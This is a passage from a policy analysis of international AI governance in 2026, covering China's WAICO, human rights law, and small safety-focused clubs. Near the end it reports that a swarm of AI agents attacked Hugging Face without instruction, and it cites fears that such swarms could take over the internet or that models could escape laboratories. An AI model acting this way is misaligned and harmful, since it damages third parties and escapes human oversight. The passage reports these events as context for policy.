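China is both a partner of the developing countries and the world's second AI power. When the G77 complained in May about concentration "mainly from the North", it left out China's 15% share of top-end computing power. Okolo and Raji, by contrast, place the dominant technology companies in both the United States and China.

China has built up its role in stages, beginning with the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Its 2024 resolution on capacity-building, 78/311, calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment. That wording suits China, which faces American controls on chip exports. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN. Such groups are informal coalitions of delegations that can coordinate positions and hold workshops but cannot commit the UN to anything.

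The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed on 26 July 2025, is a much larger step. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents it as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, gives the full list of signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

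| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
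| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business outlet Yicai. Eleven of the 37 countries in the table were on the UN's list of least developed countries when they signed. All nine states in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's declaration have signed, but most G77 members and all G7 members have not joined.

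WAICO does not yet fully exist in law. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Three days later the ministry still described the organisation as in preparation.

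A Council of member states will take decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can decide only if two-thirds of its members attend. It seeks consensus but, if every effort fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could carry a decision if all 26 voted. If only three states had ratified, two could decide for the organisation. Magliveras sees a potential problem in this early period, since nobody knows when the other signatories will ratify. China has no veto under these rules, and its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying technology and money.

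WAICO's stated functions include training, joint research, policy exchange and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a developer or impose safety rules on a member.

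Funding is the least certain element. Neither the ministry's account of the signing nor Xinhua's report of the ratification mentions a budget or members' contributions. The most concrete offer came from China. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that, the day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, also lists the places among the conference's results. Spread evenly over the G77, they would come to fewer than forty per country.

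### Does the new organisation serve the UN or compete with it?

Chinese officials say WAICO supports the UN. Its work priorities include carrying out the Global Digital Compact, and any state may join. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) backs the UN's central role, the Dialogue and the Panel. Guterres attended the signing, and KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

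Tanner and colleagues, by contrast, write that China has ambitions for "an alternative institutional structure", and SESEC reaches a similar view. SESEC also compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether open membership will produce genuine pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards by default. Participants in the expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and thought that China had delivered more capacity-building through its open-source models than through diplomacy. They also noted that there were few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with ten of the original 29 signatories being African.

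WAICO's effect on the UN effort probably differs by function. In training and joint research, it would add to a UN effort that is short of money, and a government could accept help from both. In standards, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies are already at work, and a bloc of nearly forty countries that agreed its own specifications first could settle the matter before other countries had a say. WAICO could also weaken the UN without opposing it, if China commits its money and senior officials to WAICO in Shanghai and offers only statements of support to the UN in Geneva and New York.

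Any country may join WAICO, which formally brings it close to a universal forum. But countries that join later must accept an agreement the founders have already written, which is the usual complaint about clubs.

Many members do not appear to regard signing the WAICO agreement as choosing a side, and seem to be taking offers from several. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026, and signed the agreement in July. Kenya, like Brazil, was a partner at the G7 summit before it signed. Zambia helped China to found the Group of Friends and signed the agreement, then abstained on the Russian text in November because of the missing funding.

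### Inclusion as a shield

Critics can object that governments use the language of inclusion to protect control over their own populations or the interests of their own industries. Some evidence supports this. The G77's statements raised sovereignty and policy space, and also insisted that states, not other participants, should determine the outcome. WAICO, whose signatories include Myanmar, Belarus and Iran, lists respect for "the diversity of civilizations" among its founding principles, a phrase that governments can use to deflect outside criticism. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking covers governments in general, not only Southern ones, and reflects whoever chose to respond, so it is weak evidence of public opinion in the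 South. It does suggest that governments' priorities differ from those of some of the people they claim to represent.

China's position combines principle with commercial interest. *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, defines digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". A poor country may well value that freedom. The definition also suits China as a supplier, because its main competitor is urging customers not to buy from it. It is much narrower than the South Centre's definition, which is control over data. The Shanghai chair's statement calls for sharing research with "sound intellectual property protection" but does not mention technology transfer, which the G77 had requested in Geneva ten days earlier.

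Supporters can reply that the G77 is open about its industrial aims. It says it wants economic diversification and, in May, spoke of industrialisation. Rich countries pursue the same aims through export controls, subsidies and arrangements such as Pax Silica, and few people conclude that their concern for safety is false. The group also condemned surveillance in May and asked in April for a discussion of corporate accountability, which would be odd choices if inclusion were only a cover for control. Low internet access in these countries is also a problem regardless of their governments' motives.

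The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for computing power, trained regulators or travel money, because people benefit from these even if their government has mixed motives. It is a stronger argument against sovereign ownership of data and decisions reserved for states, since both give governments power without saying how citizens could hold them to account. Independent checks on who receives the money and equipment would ease some suspicion. The South Centre has asked for "auditable" outcomes, but the G77 did not include them in its test of success.

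## The case for human rights law as the common foundation

Human rights advocates also want AI governance to include every country, but they would limit how governments may use the sovereignty that the G77 defends. They propose basing AI governance on international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil people's rights. Governments would then not need to negotiate new values for AI, because almost all of them have already accepted the values in human rights law.

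In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of civil society groups from several continents, asked the first Global Dialogue to base its agenda on international law, including human rights law. After the meeting, it and four other coalitions wrote Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), urging governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one". The G77, by contrast, had told the Dialogue that AI was a development issue first. The coalitions also judge inclusion by which people take part, not only which states. They complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented in Geneva, and asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas.

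### Whom the law binds and what it requires

Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them. The two main ones, both from 1966, are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers rights including life, privacy and free expression, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers rights including health, work and education. More than 170 states have joined each. The United States has ratified the civil and political covenant but not the economic and social one, while China has done the reverse. Customary law also prohibits every state from committing torture and arbitrary killing, regardless of which treaties it has ratified.

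To respect a right, a government must not violate it, so its police may not use facial recognition to punish peaceful protest. To protect a right, it must stop others from doing so, for example by outlawing recruitment software that rejects applicants because they are women. To fulfil a right, it must take steps such as letting people appeal to a human official when an automated system refuses them a benefit. The duty to protect matters especially for AI because private companies build most of it. A government that leaves them unregulated may be breaking its own obligations.

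A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. Governments may limit many others, including privacy and expression, if they can justify the limit. A court asks whether a clear and accessible law authorises the measure (legality) and whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, such as public safety. It then asks whether the government needs the measure or could use a less intrusive one (necessity), and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the people affected (proportionality). The test does not depend on any particular technology, so judges can apply it to AI systems that did not exist when states wrote the treaties.

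These treaties do not place duties directly on companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out a responsibility for companies to respect human rights, alongside the state's duty to protect them and the need for remedies. A company meets this responsibility mainly through due diligence. It identifies the harm its products could do, acts to prevent or reduce it, checks whether this worked and reports publicly on what it did.

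Practical guidance for AI developers is still in preparation. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, where the UN human rights office and the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility launched a project on due diligence for teams that design AI products. The two organisations plan to publish a guide in early 2027. Participants stressed that the responsibility applies to companies of every size, though start-ups often depend on larger firms for models, data and computing power and have less capacity to carry it out.

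### The test applied to a Dutch welfare system

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication), or SyRI, to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI combined personal records from separate agencies and used a risk model to flag people for investigation. Five organisations and two individuals sued the state. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The American Society of International Law notes that the court also considered the privacy article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so lawyers outside Europe can draw on the reasoning.

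On legality, the judges did not decide whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough, because they found a decisive fault elsewhere. On the aim, they accepted the government's claim that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need". OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this somewhat disappointing, but consistent with the latitude that the European Convention gives governments.

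The court found SyRI disproportionate because it did not strike a "fair balance" between fighting fraud and intruding on private life. It held that a government has a special responsibility to strike that balance when it introduces new technology. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it reached its results. It also did not routinely tell people that they had been flagged. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court of potential threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

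The court declared the legislation non-binding (Dommering, 2020, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*), and the government did not appeal. The claimants did not need to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, because the government had to justify the system and could not do so while keeping it secret. But the court accepted the system's aim, which left room for a more transparent successor. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider data-sharing law that opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

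### What UNESCO, the UN human rights office and the Council of Europe have added

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation turns much of this reasoning into advice for governments. It begins with four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusion; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Under the Recommendation, anyone who chooses to use AI for a task should be able to show that the choice is proportionate to a legitimate aim and scientifically sound. Governments should introduce impact assessments that identify a system's benefits and risks, including its effects on human rights, and set out how to prevent and monitor harm. UNESCO separately helps countries assess their readiness for AI.

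The Recommendation also states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, that people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to it, and that legal responsibility should always rest with a person or organisation, not the AI system. These are unusually firm statements for a text that China and Russia both accepted, although the United States was outside UNESCO at the time. Governments may have accepted them partly because they demand little of them in practice. Without an agreed definition of mass surveillance or an inspector to apply it, a government can maintain that its own camera network is not mass surveillance.

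Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave his office's position in Geneva. He called human rights law "a binding legal framework" and due diligence and impact assessments "essential", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. He said human oversight would require an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to do the job, and the power to alter or stop the system. He argued for including every country because each contributes something to AI, whether data, minerals, labour, markets or computing power, and should therefore have a stake in shaping it and benefiting from it.

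Türk compared AI with medicines, which undergo 10 to 15 years of trials and review before they reach patients. The comparison supports stronger rules than his office can provide, because medicines regulators can refuse to approve a product, while his office can advise governments and report on abuses. A state could fulfil its duty to protect by creating a similar regulator for AI, but human rights law does not explicitly require one.

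The Council of Europe has turned the principles into a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. No member had yet ratified it, so it was not in force.

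The convention also leaves states considerable choice. Public authorities must follow its principles, but for private companies each party may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. The convention exempts activities that protect national security. It also generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters for frontier risk because a developer may test a very capable model, or use it internally, long before the public can use it.

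Human rights commitments may be universal, but most developing countries did not help to draft the only binding treaty that applies them specifically to AI, the Council of Europe's convention. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the states that did: the Council's 46 members, its observers and six others (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). None was African, and no African state has signed. States that did not take part in the drafting must wait until the convention is in force, and may then join only by invitation.

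### Catastrophic risk and fair access as questions of rights

The right to life can bring frontier risk into this framework. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in General Comment No. 36 that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. They extended this duty to activities on a state's territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. On that reading, a government that hosts an AI developer has obligations to anyone, in any country, whom a dangerous model might kill. This gives some legal support to the inclusion-first argument that countries exposed to a risk should have a say in how others control it.

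Judges have already applied the right to life to hazardous activities. In Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger about two years earlier and they had not done enough. A lawyer could make a similar argument against a government that ignored credible tests showing that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

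The argument is weaker for dangers that experts dispute. A warning about gas at a particular site is easier to act on than a forecast that people may lose control of future AI systems, and a court would have to decide whether such a forecast made the danger foreseeable. The right to life also does not specify which tests to require or which capabilities are too dangerous. The Committee's interpretations are not binding, the United States denies that the covenant applies outside its territory, and China has not ratified the covenant.

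Article 15 of the economic and social covenant, which recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, could provide a legal basis for fair access to AI. In Geneva, South Korea's ambassador described access to AI as "a basic right to be enjoyed" and cited a Human Rights Council resolution that his country had helped to lead, on everyone's right to benefit from new digital technologies. This approach would let the G77 claim access as a right instead of requesting it as help.

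The claim would be hard to enforce, however. The covenant asks states to realise economic and social rights progressively, within their available resources, and it does not specify what a rich country owes a poor one. The United States, the country with the most AI computing power, is not a party. Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their work. Universal Music Group's representative cited the article in Geneva to argue that artists must control whether developers use their music to build AI systems. Article 15 therefore supports both wider access to AI models and consent requirements that could make them more expensive to build.

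The right to science also differs from the G77's position in that it belongs to individuals, not governments. A state that obtained computing power from abroad and reserved it for its security services would have gained access to technology without fulfilling anyone's right.

### The red lines of July 2026

Civil society groups made their most concrete request in the read-out of 31 July. They wanted the Co-Chairs' summary of the Dialogue to call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights, and they suggested an "illustrative, not exhaustive" list:

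- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to detrimental or adverse treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force
- AI targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI systems that meaningfully enhance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The legal test applies most easily to mass surveillance and social scoring. Both intrude on large numbers of people who are not individually suspected of anything, so necessity and proportionality are hard to show. UNESCO's member states have already rejected both on paper. Manipulative design is harder to define because much ordinary advertising also aims to influence people. The two demands about the use of force met a procedural obstacle because the Dialogue does not cover military AI.

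The final item adds a central concern of frontier safety to a human rights list, even though some advocates worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Unlike most of the others, it concerns what a system can do rather than how someone uses it. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen more dangerous violates nobody's rights while it is unused. A ban would therefore have to rest on the state's duty to protect life, and somebody would have to test the model before release. The coalitions did not define how much help counts as "meaningfully" enhancing a threat.

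They also overstated the existing support for red lines by saying that the General Assembly "explicitly" endorsed prohibitions or moratoria in the American-led resolution of March 2024. The Assembly did call on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. That supports the principle behind the list but not the list itself, because the resolution did not name any such system and addressed use, not development.

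At the meeting on 8 July, participants in a session on red lines argued that policymakers should act on the harms that rights groups have already documented instead of waiting for scientific consensus. The argument is persuasive for some harms. Nighat Dad, founder of the Pakistan-based Digital Rights Foundation, told the Dialogue that her organisation had recorded more than 23,000 cases of technology-facilitated abuse through a helpline it had run for ten years. She said groups like hers had documented fake intimate images of women years before the problem reached global policy discussions. Such records cannot exist for a capability that nobody has yet misused, so policymakers will have to rely more on tests and forecasts when they make decisions about biological or nuclear threats.

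According to the UN Innovation Network, the Co-Chairs' summary lists four areas of convergence. One is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, need attention throughout the AI life cycle. None of the four, as the network describes them, includes a call for prohibitions.

### Objections about companies, enforcement and timing

One objection is that human rights law does not directly bind the companies that build the leading models. Supporters reply that states can bind them, and some already do. South Korea's ambassador said that his country's AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact systems to assess how those systems could affect fundamental rights. Brazil's representative described a recent decree that prohibits creating synthetic intimate images of real people, and said that his country bases its approach to platform liability on the Guiding Principles.

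The reply works best for countries that companies cannot ignore. Dad argued that AI companies carry out meaningful assessments where the law forces them to, mainly in the European Union, and then sell the same systems elsewhere without an equivalent process. She said most of what they produce is "documentation", not due diligence. She did not present a survey of company practice, but the incentive she described is plausible, because assessments cost money and a small market has little power to demand them. A poor country may have the same legal duty to protect its people as Germany but much less leverage. Human rights advocates therefore need regulators with staff and technical skills, which the G77 also wants. The Tech Global Institute, which works on technology and accountability in the Global South, proposed in Geneva that public money fund regional centres to test imported models before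 governments and companies deploy them.

Enforcement is also weak. The world has no global human rights court, and the UN's expert committees cannot compel states to follow their conclusions. Regional courts can issue binding judgments but depend on governments to comply. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* shows how little a victory may achieve. The Moscow authorities used facial recognition to identify Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful lone protester, from images on Telegram, and then to find and arrest him on the underground. Strasbourg Observers (2024) report that he challenged the vagueness of the technology's legal basis and the need to use it. In July 2023 the court ruled that the authorities' use of his data was not "necessary in a democratic society".

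By then Russia had left the European Convention. The court could still hear the case because the events predated Russia's departure, but the case note *Glukhin v Russia* records that the Russian government submitted initial observations and then took no further part. Russia had also passed a law in 2022 that ended its compliance with the court's new judgments. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a national court could refuse to apply legislation that conflicted with a treaty, and the government accepted the result. Human rights law thus restrains AI most reliably in countries where the government already obeys its judges, and these are often not the countries with the harshest surveillance.

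Supporters can fairly respond that the UN's own texts and bodies on AI are even weaker, since none of them can bind a state. Human rights law has treaties, courts in several regions and a Universal Periodic Review, in which governments regularly examine one another's records. The civil society coalitions want governments to report on AI in those reviews. Governments could start doing so without negotiating a new institution, though reporting would not force them to change their policies.

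Another difficulty is that many human rights claims concern one person and reach a court only after the harm is done. Glukhin was arrested in 2019, and the judgment became final in October 2023. The SyRI case is a partial exception, because organisations brought most of the claim and the court set aside the legislation for everyone without waiting for proof of individual damage. By then, however, the legislation had been in force for about six years.

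Advocates put more weight on prevention, through due diligence and impact assessments before anyone deploys a system. The Dutch government now has a register of the algorithms it uses and a standard method for assessing their effects on fundamental rights. The quality of such assessments depends on the evidence behind them. Alvitta Ottley, a computer scientist on the Scientific Panel, told the Dialogue that researchers can easily measure a model's speed and accuracy but know very little about how AI affects people's decisions, including those of doctors and public servants. An executive from the South Korean telecoms company KT said that companies define risk differently, which creates problems when their AI agents interact. Assessing each agent alone could miss a harm that arises only when they work together.

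Prevention matters even more for frontier risk, because a court cannot compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. The coalitions asked for a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They did not explain how much precaution a small chance of enormous harm would justify, and judges have rarely had to decide such a question.

### Uneven support among governments

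In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns compared the statements that governments made in Geneva. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the G77's statement. The Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The scholars conclude that governments are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights.

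Counting references to human rights exaggerates a real division between states. The Group of 77 described safeguards against bias and discrimination, and respect for international law, as "essential", and these partly overlap with human rights. Uruguay delivered the G77's statement and invoked human rights in its own, which suggests that the group's statement omitted them because members could not all agree to include them, not because they all rejected them. Japan did not mention human rights in its statement but has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Australia invoked them and took part in drafting the convention but has not signed it.

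Some support is also weaker than it looks. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a strong statement in favour of human rights from the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries. The endorsements came from current and former members of the coalition's Advisory Network, a group of experts from outside government. The statement is good evidence of what those experts want, but it does not show that the 41 governments have committed to it.

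If the G77, the largest group of states, remains silent on human rights in its agreed language, it will be difficult to negotiate a text that makes them the foundation of the "common understandings" due at the second Dialogue. Ayalew and his colleagues think states are most likely to make commitments on access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. Human rights advocates could build on this by seeking support for regulators who can carry out impact assessments, which would meet the G77's request for "concrete support" and protect people from harmful systems. Governments would find it harder to agree that independent courts or outside experts should examine government use of AI.

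## The rival case for small clubs focused on catastrophic risk

The Advisory Body, the G77 and the human rights advocates disagree about what AI governance is for, but all of them want every country involved. Advocates of small clubs think that approach is too slow for the gravest dangers. They rarely object to the UN spreading skills and access, and Kerry even wants it to concentrate on this. On frontier risk, they argue that because a few states and firms build the most capable systems, an agreement among those few could cover most of the danger, and they could reach it sooner and enforce it more strictly than 193 governments could. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of China's new organisation, says that the founders of a club accept a smaller membership in exchange for cohesion.

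### Two versions of the argument

The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers extinction a likely result of using present methods to build AI far beyond human abilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The two governments would therefore start the agreement, sit as the first members of its Executive Council and bring in other states over time. The researchers want few decision-makers because a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops.

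Their verification system depends on hardware. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and few companies make them, so inspectors could find the chips and check their use. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

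In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules and work together against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, so he cares who leads in building it as well as how safely they build it.

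None of these proposed clubs combines wide coverage with high trust. A club that includes the United States and China would cover nearly all the danger, since the two countries dominate high-end computing, but its members do not trust each other and would need intrusive inspections. A club of democracies could share secrets more easily but would leave out China, the strongest competitor.

Both versions still share most of their premises, and the inclusion-first camp does not reject all of them.

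| Premise | Inclusion-first response |
|---|---|
| The worst dangers come from the most capable systems | Partly denied: Guterres ranks runaway AI as an existential threat, but many rights groups and Southern governments put other harms first |
| Few states and firms build those systems | Accepted for now, and the G77 complains about it; some deny that it will last |
| A few parties can agree and adapt faster | Largely accepted: the Advisory Body praised two financial bodies that started small |
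| Members can verify one another's compliance | Disputed, because dangerous work may move to countries outside the club |
| Benefits and penalties will bring outsiders into line | Denied as a fair basis for rules, and the G77 has criticised restrictions on technology |
| Members will protect people in countries that have no say | Denied by almost everyone in the camp |

theglobal.blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026) challenges the second premise. If a few countries will always dominate, the rest can only choose a patron. If cheaper open models and spreading expertise keep narrowing the gap, they have room to build for themselves, and the Smart Africa alliance set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025 to pool its members' resources. But a narrower gap would also mean that more countries could build dangerous systems, and a small club would then cover less of the risk.

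Scher and colleagues agree that "for a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries". Both they and the UN's supporters want everyone to follow the rules, so their dispute is mainly about who writes them. The limit of 16 chips would bind a university in Nairobi, though Kenya would have no seat on the first Executive Council.

### The summits from Bletchley to Paris

Twenty-eight countries, the European Union and the leading AI developers attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China attended and signed a declaration saying that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. About ten governments, the European Union and the main Western developers then agreed, without China, that governments should help test new models before release.

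The participants kept part of this promise. By the end of 2024, British and American officials had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but under voluntary arrangements that gave them no power to block a release. The summit participants also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. He delivered the full version in January 2025 and now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, so the club's work helped prepare for a universal body.

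At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. China's government did not endorse the Seoul declarations, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledge. Most of the large American signatories published a framework in time, but xAI had only a draft, and Zhipu and the French developer Mistral had none. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance.

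France and India chaired the third summit in Paris in February 2025. It included far more countries and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked for the Advisory Body, reports in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that many attendees saw Paris as more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

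RUSI's account suggests that the Paris summit lost its focus because the United States changed its position, though defenders of clubs could cite Paris as evidence that a group loses its focus when it grows. The Times reported that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." The United States was the most powerful founding member, so a smaller meeting would have faced the same problem. The next summit, in New Delhi, put development first.

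### The safety institutes and the G7

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect the public institutes that test advanced AI. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member. The institutes ran joint tests and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments will find it hard to agree on whether a model is dangerous if their scientists measure it differently.

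In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network later dropped "safety" from its name. But the testing continued. In May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, the American centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its pre-release testing agreements.

A presidential order the following month may weaken the network more than the new names did. It creates a classified process for identifying the most advanced models and a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the scheme, while the standards agency that houses the American centre is only consulted. Security agencies may well be less willing than a standards body to share results with Kenya or Singapore.

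The G7 focused on what companies disclose. In October 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process, its leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2025, the OECD started a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code, but the G7 created no body to audit their reports.

The G7 has kept the process going without giving it much political weight. The reporting framework was updated at the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the process in the texts from the leaders' summit in Évian, France, a month later. The hosts invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch, where they discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Five partner countries, including India and Egypt, also took part in the summit's discussions.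 Leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online, and their other talks on AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of incidents.

### The laboratories' calls to slow down

The heads of the leading laboratories went further in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly, both because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

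Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not insist on this order, and warned that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

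Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept embedded evaluators as well. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them is a much weaker commitment, because a dangerous model can cause harm inside a laboratory or escape from one.

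These were public statements, not a negotiated agreement. The companies had made these promises quickly, but two months later Amodei, the leading proponent of pacing, thought they needed to be backed by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, described its other measures as voluntary and unilateral, and asked for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

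The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei's own text gives some support to this suspicion, since he argued that pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

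### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed to limited cooperation in Washington that month. They created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's version uses the ordinary term.

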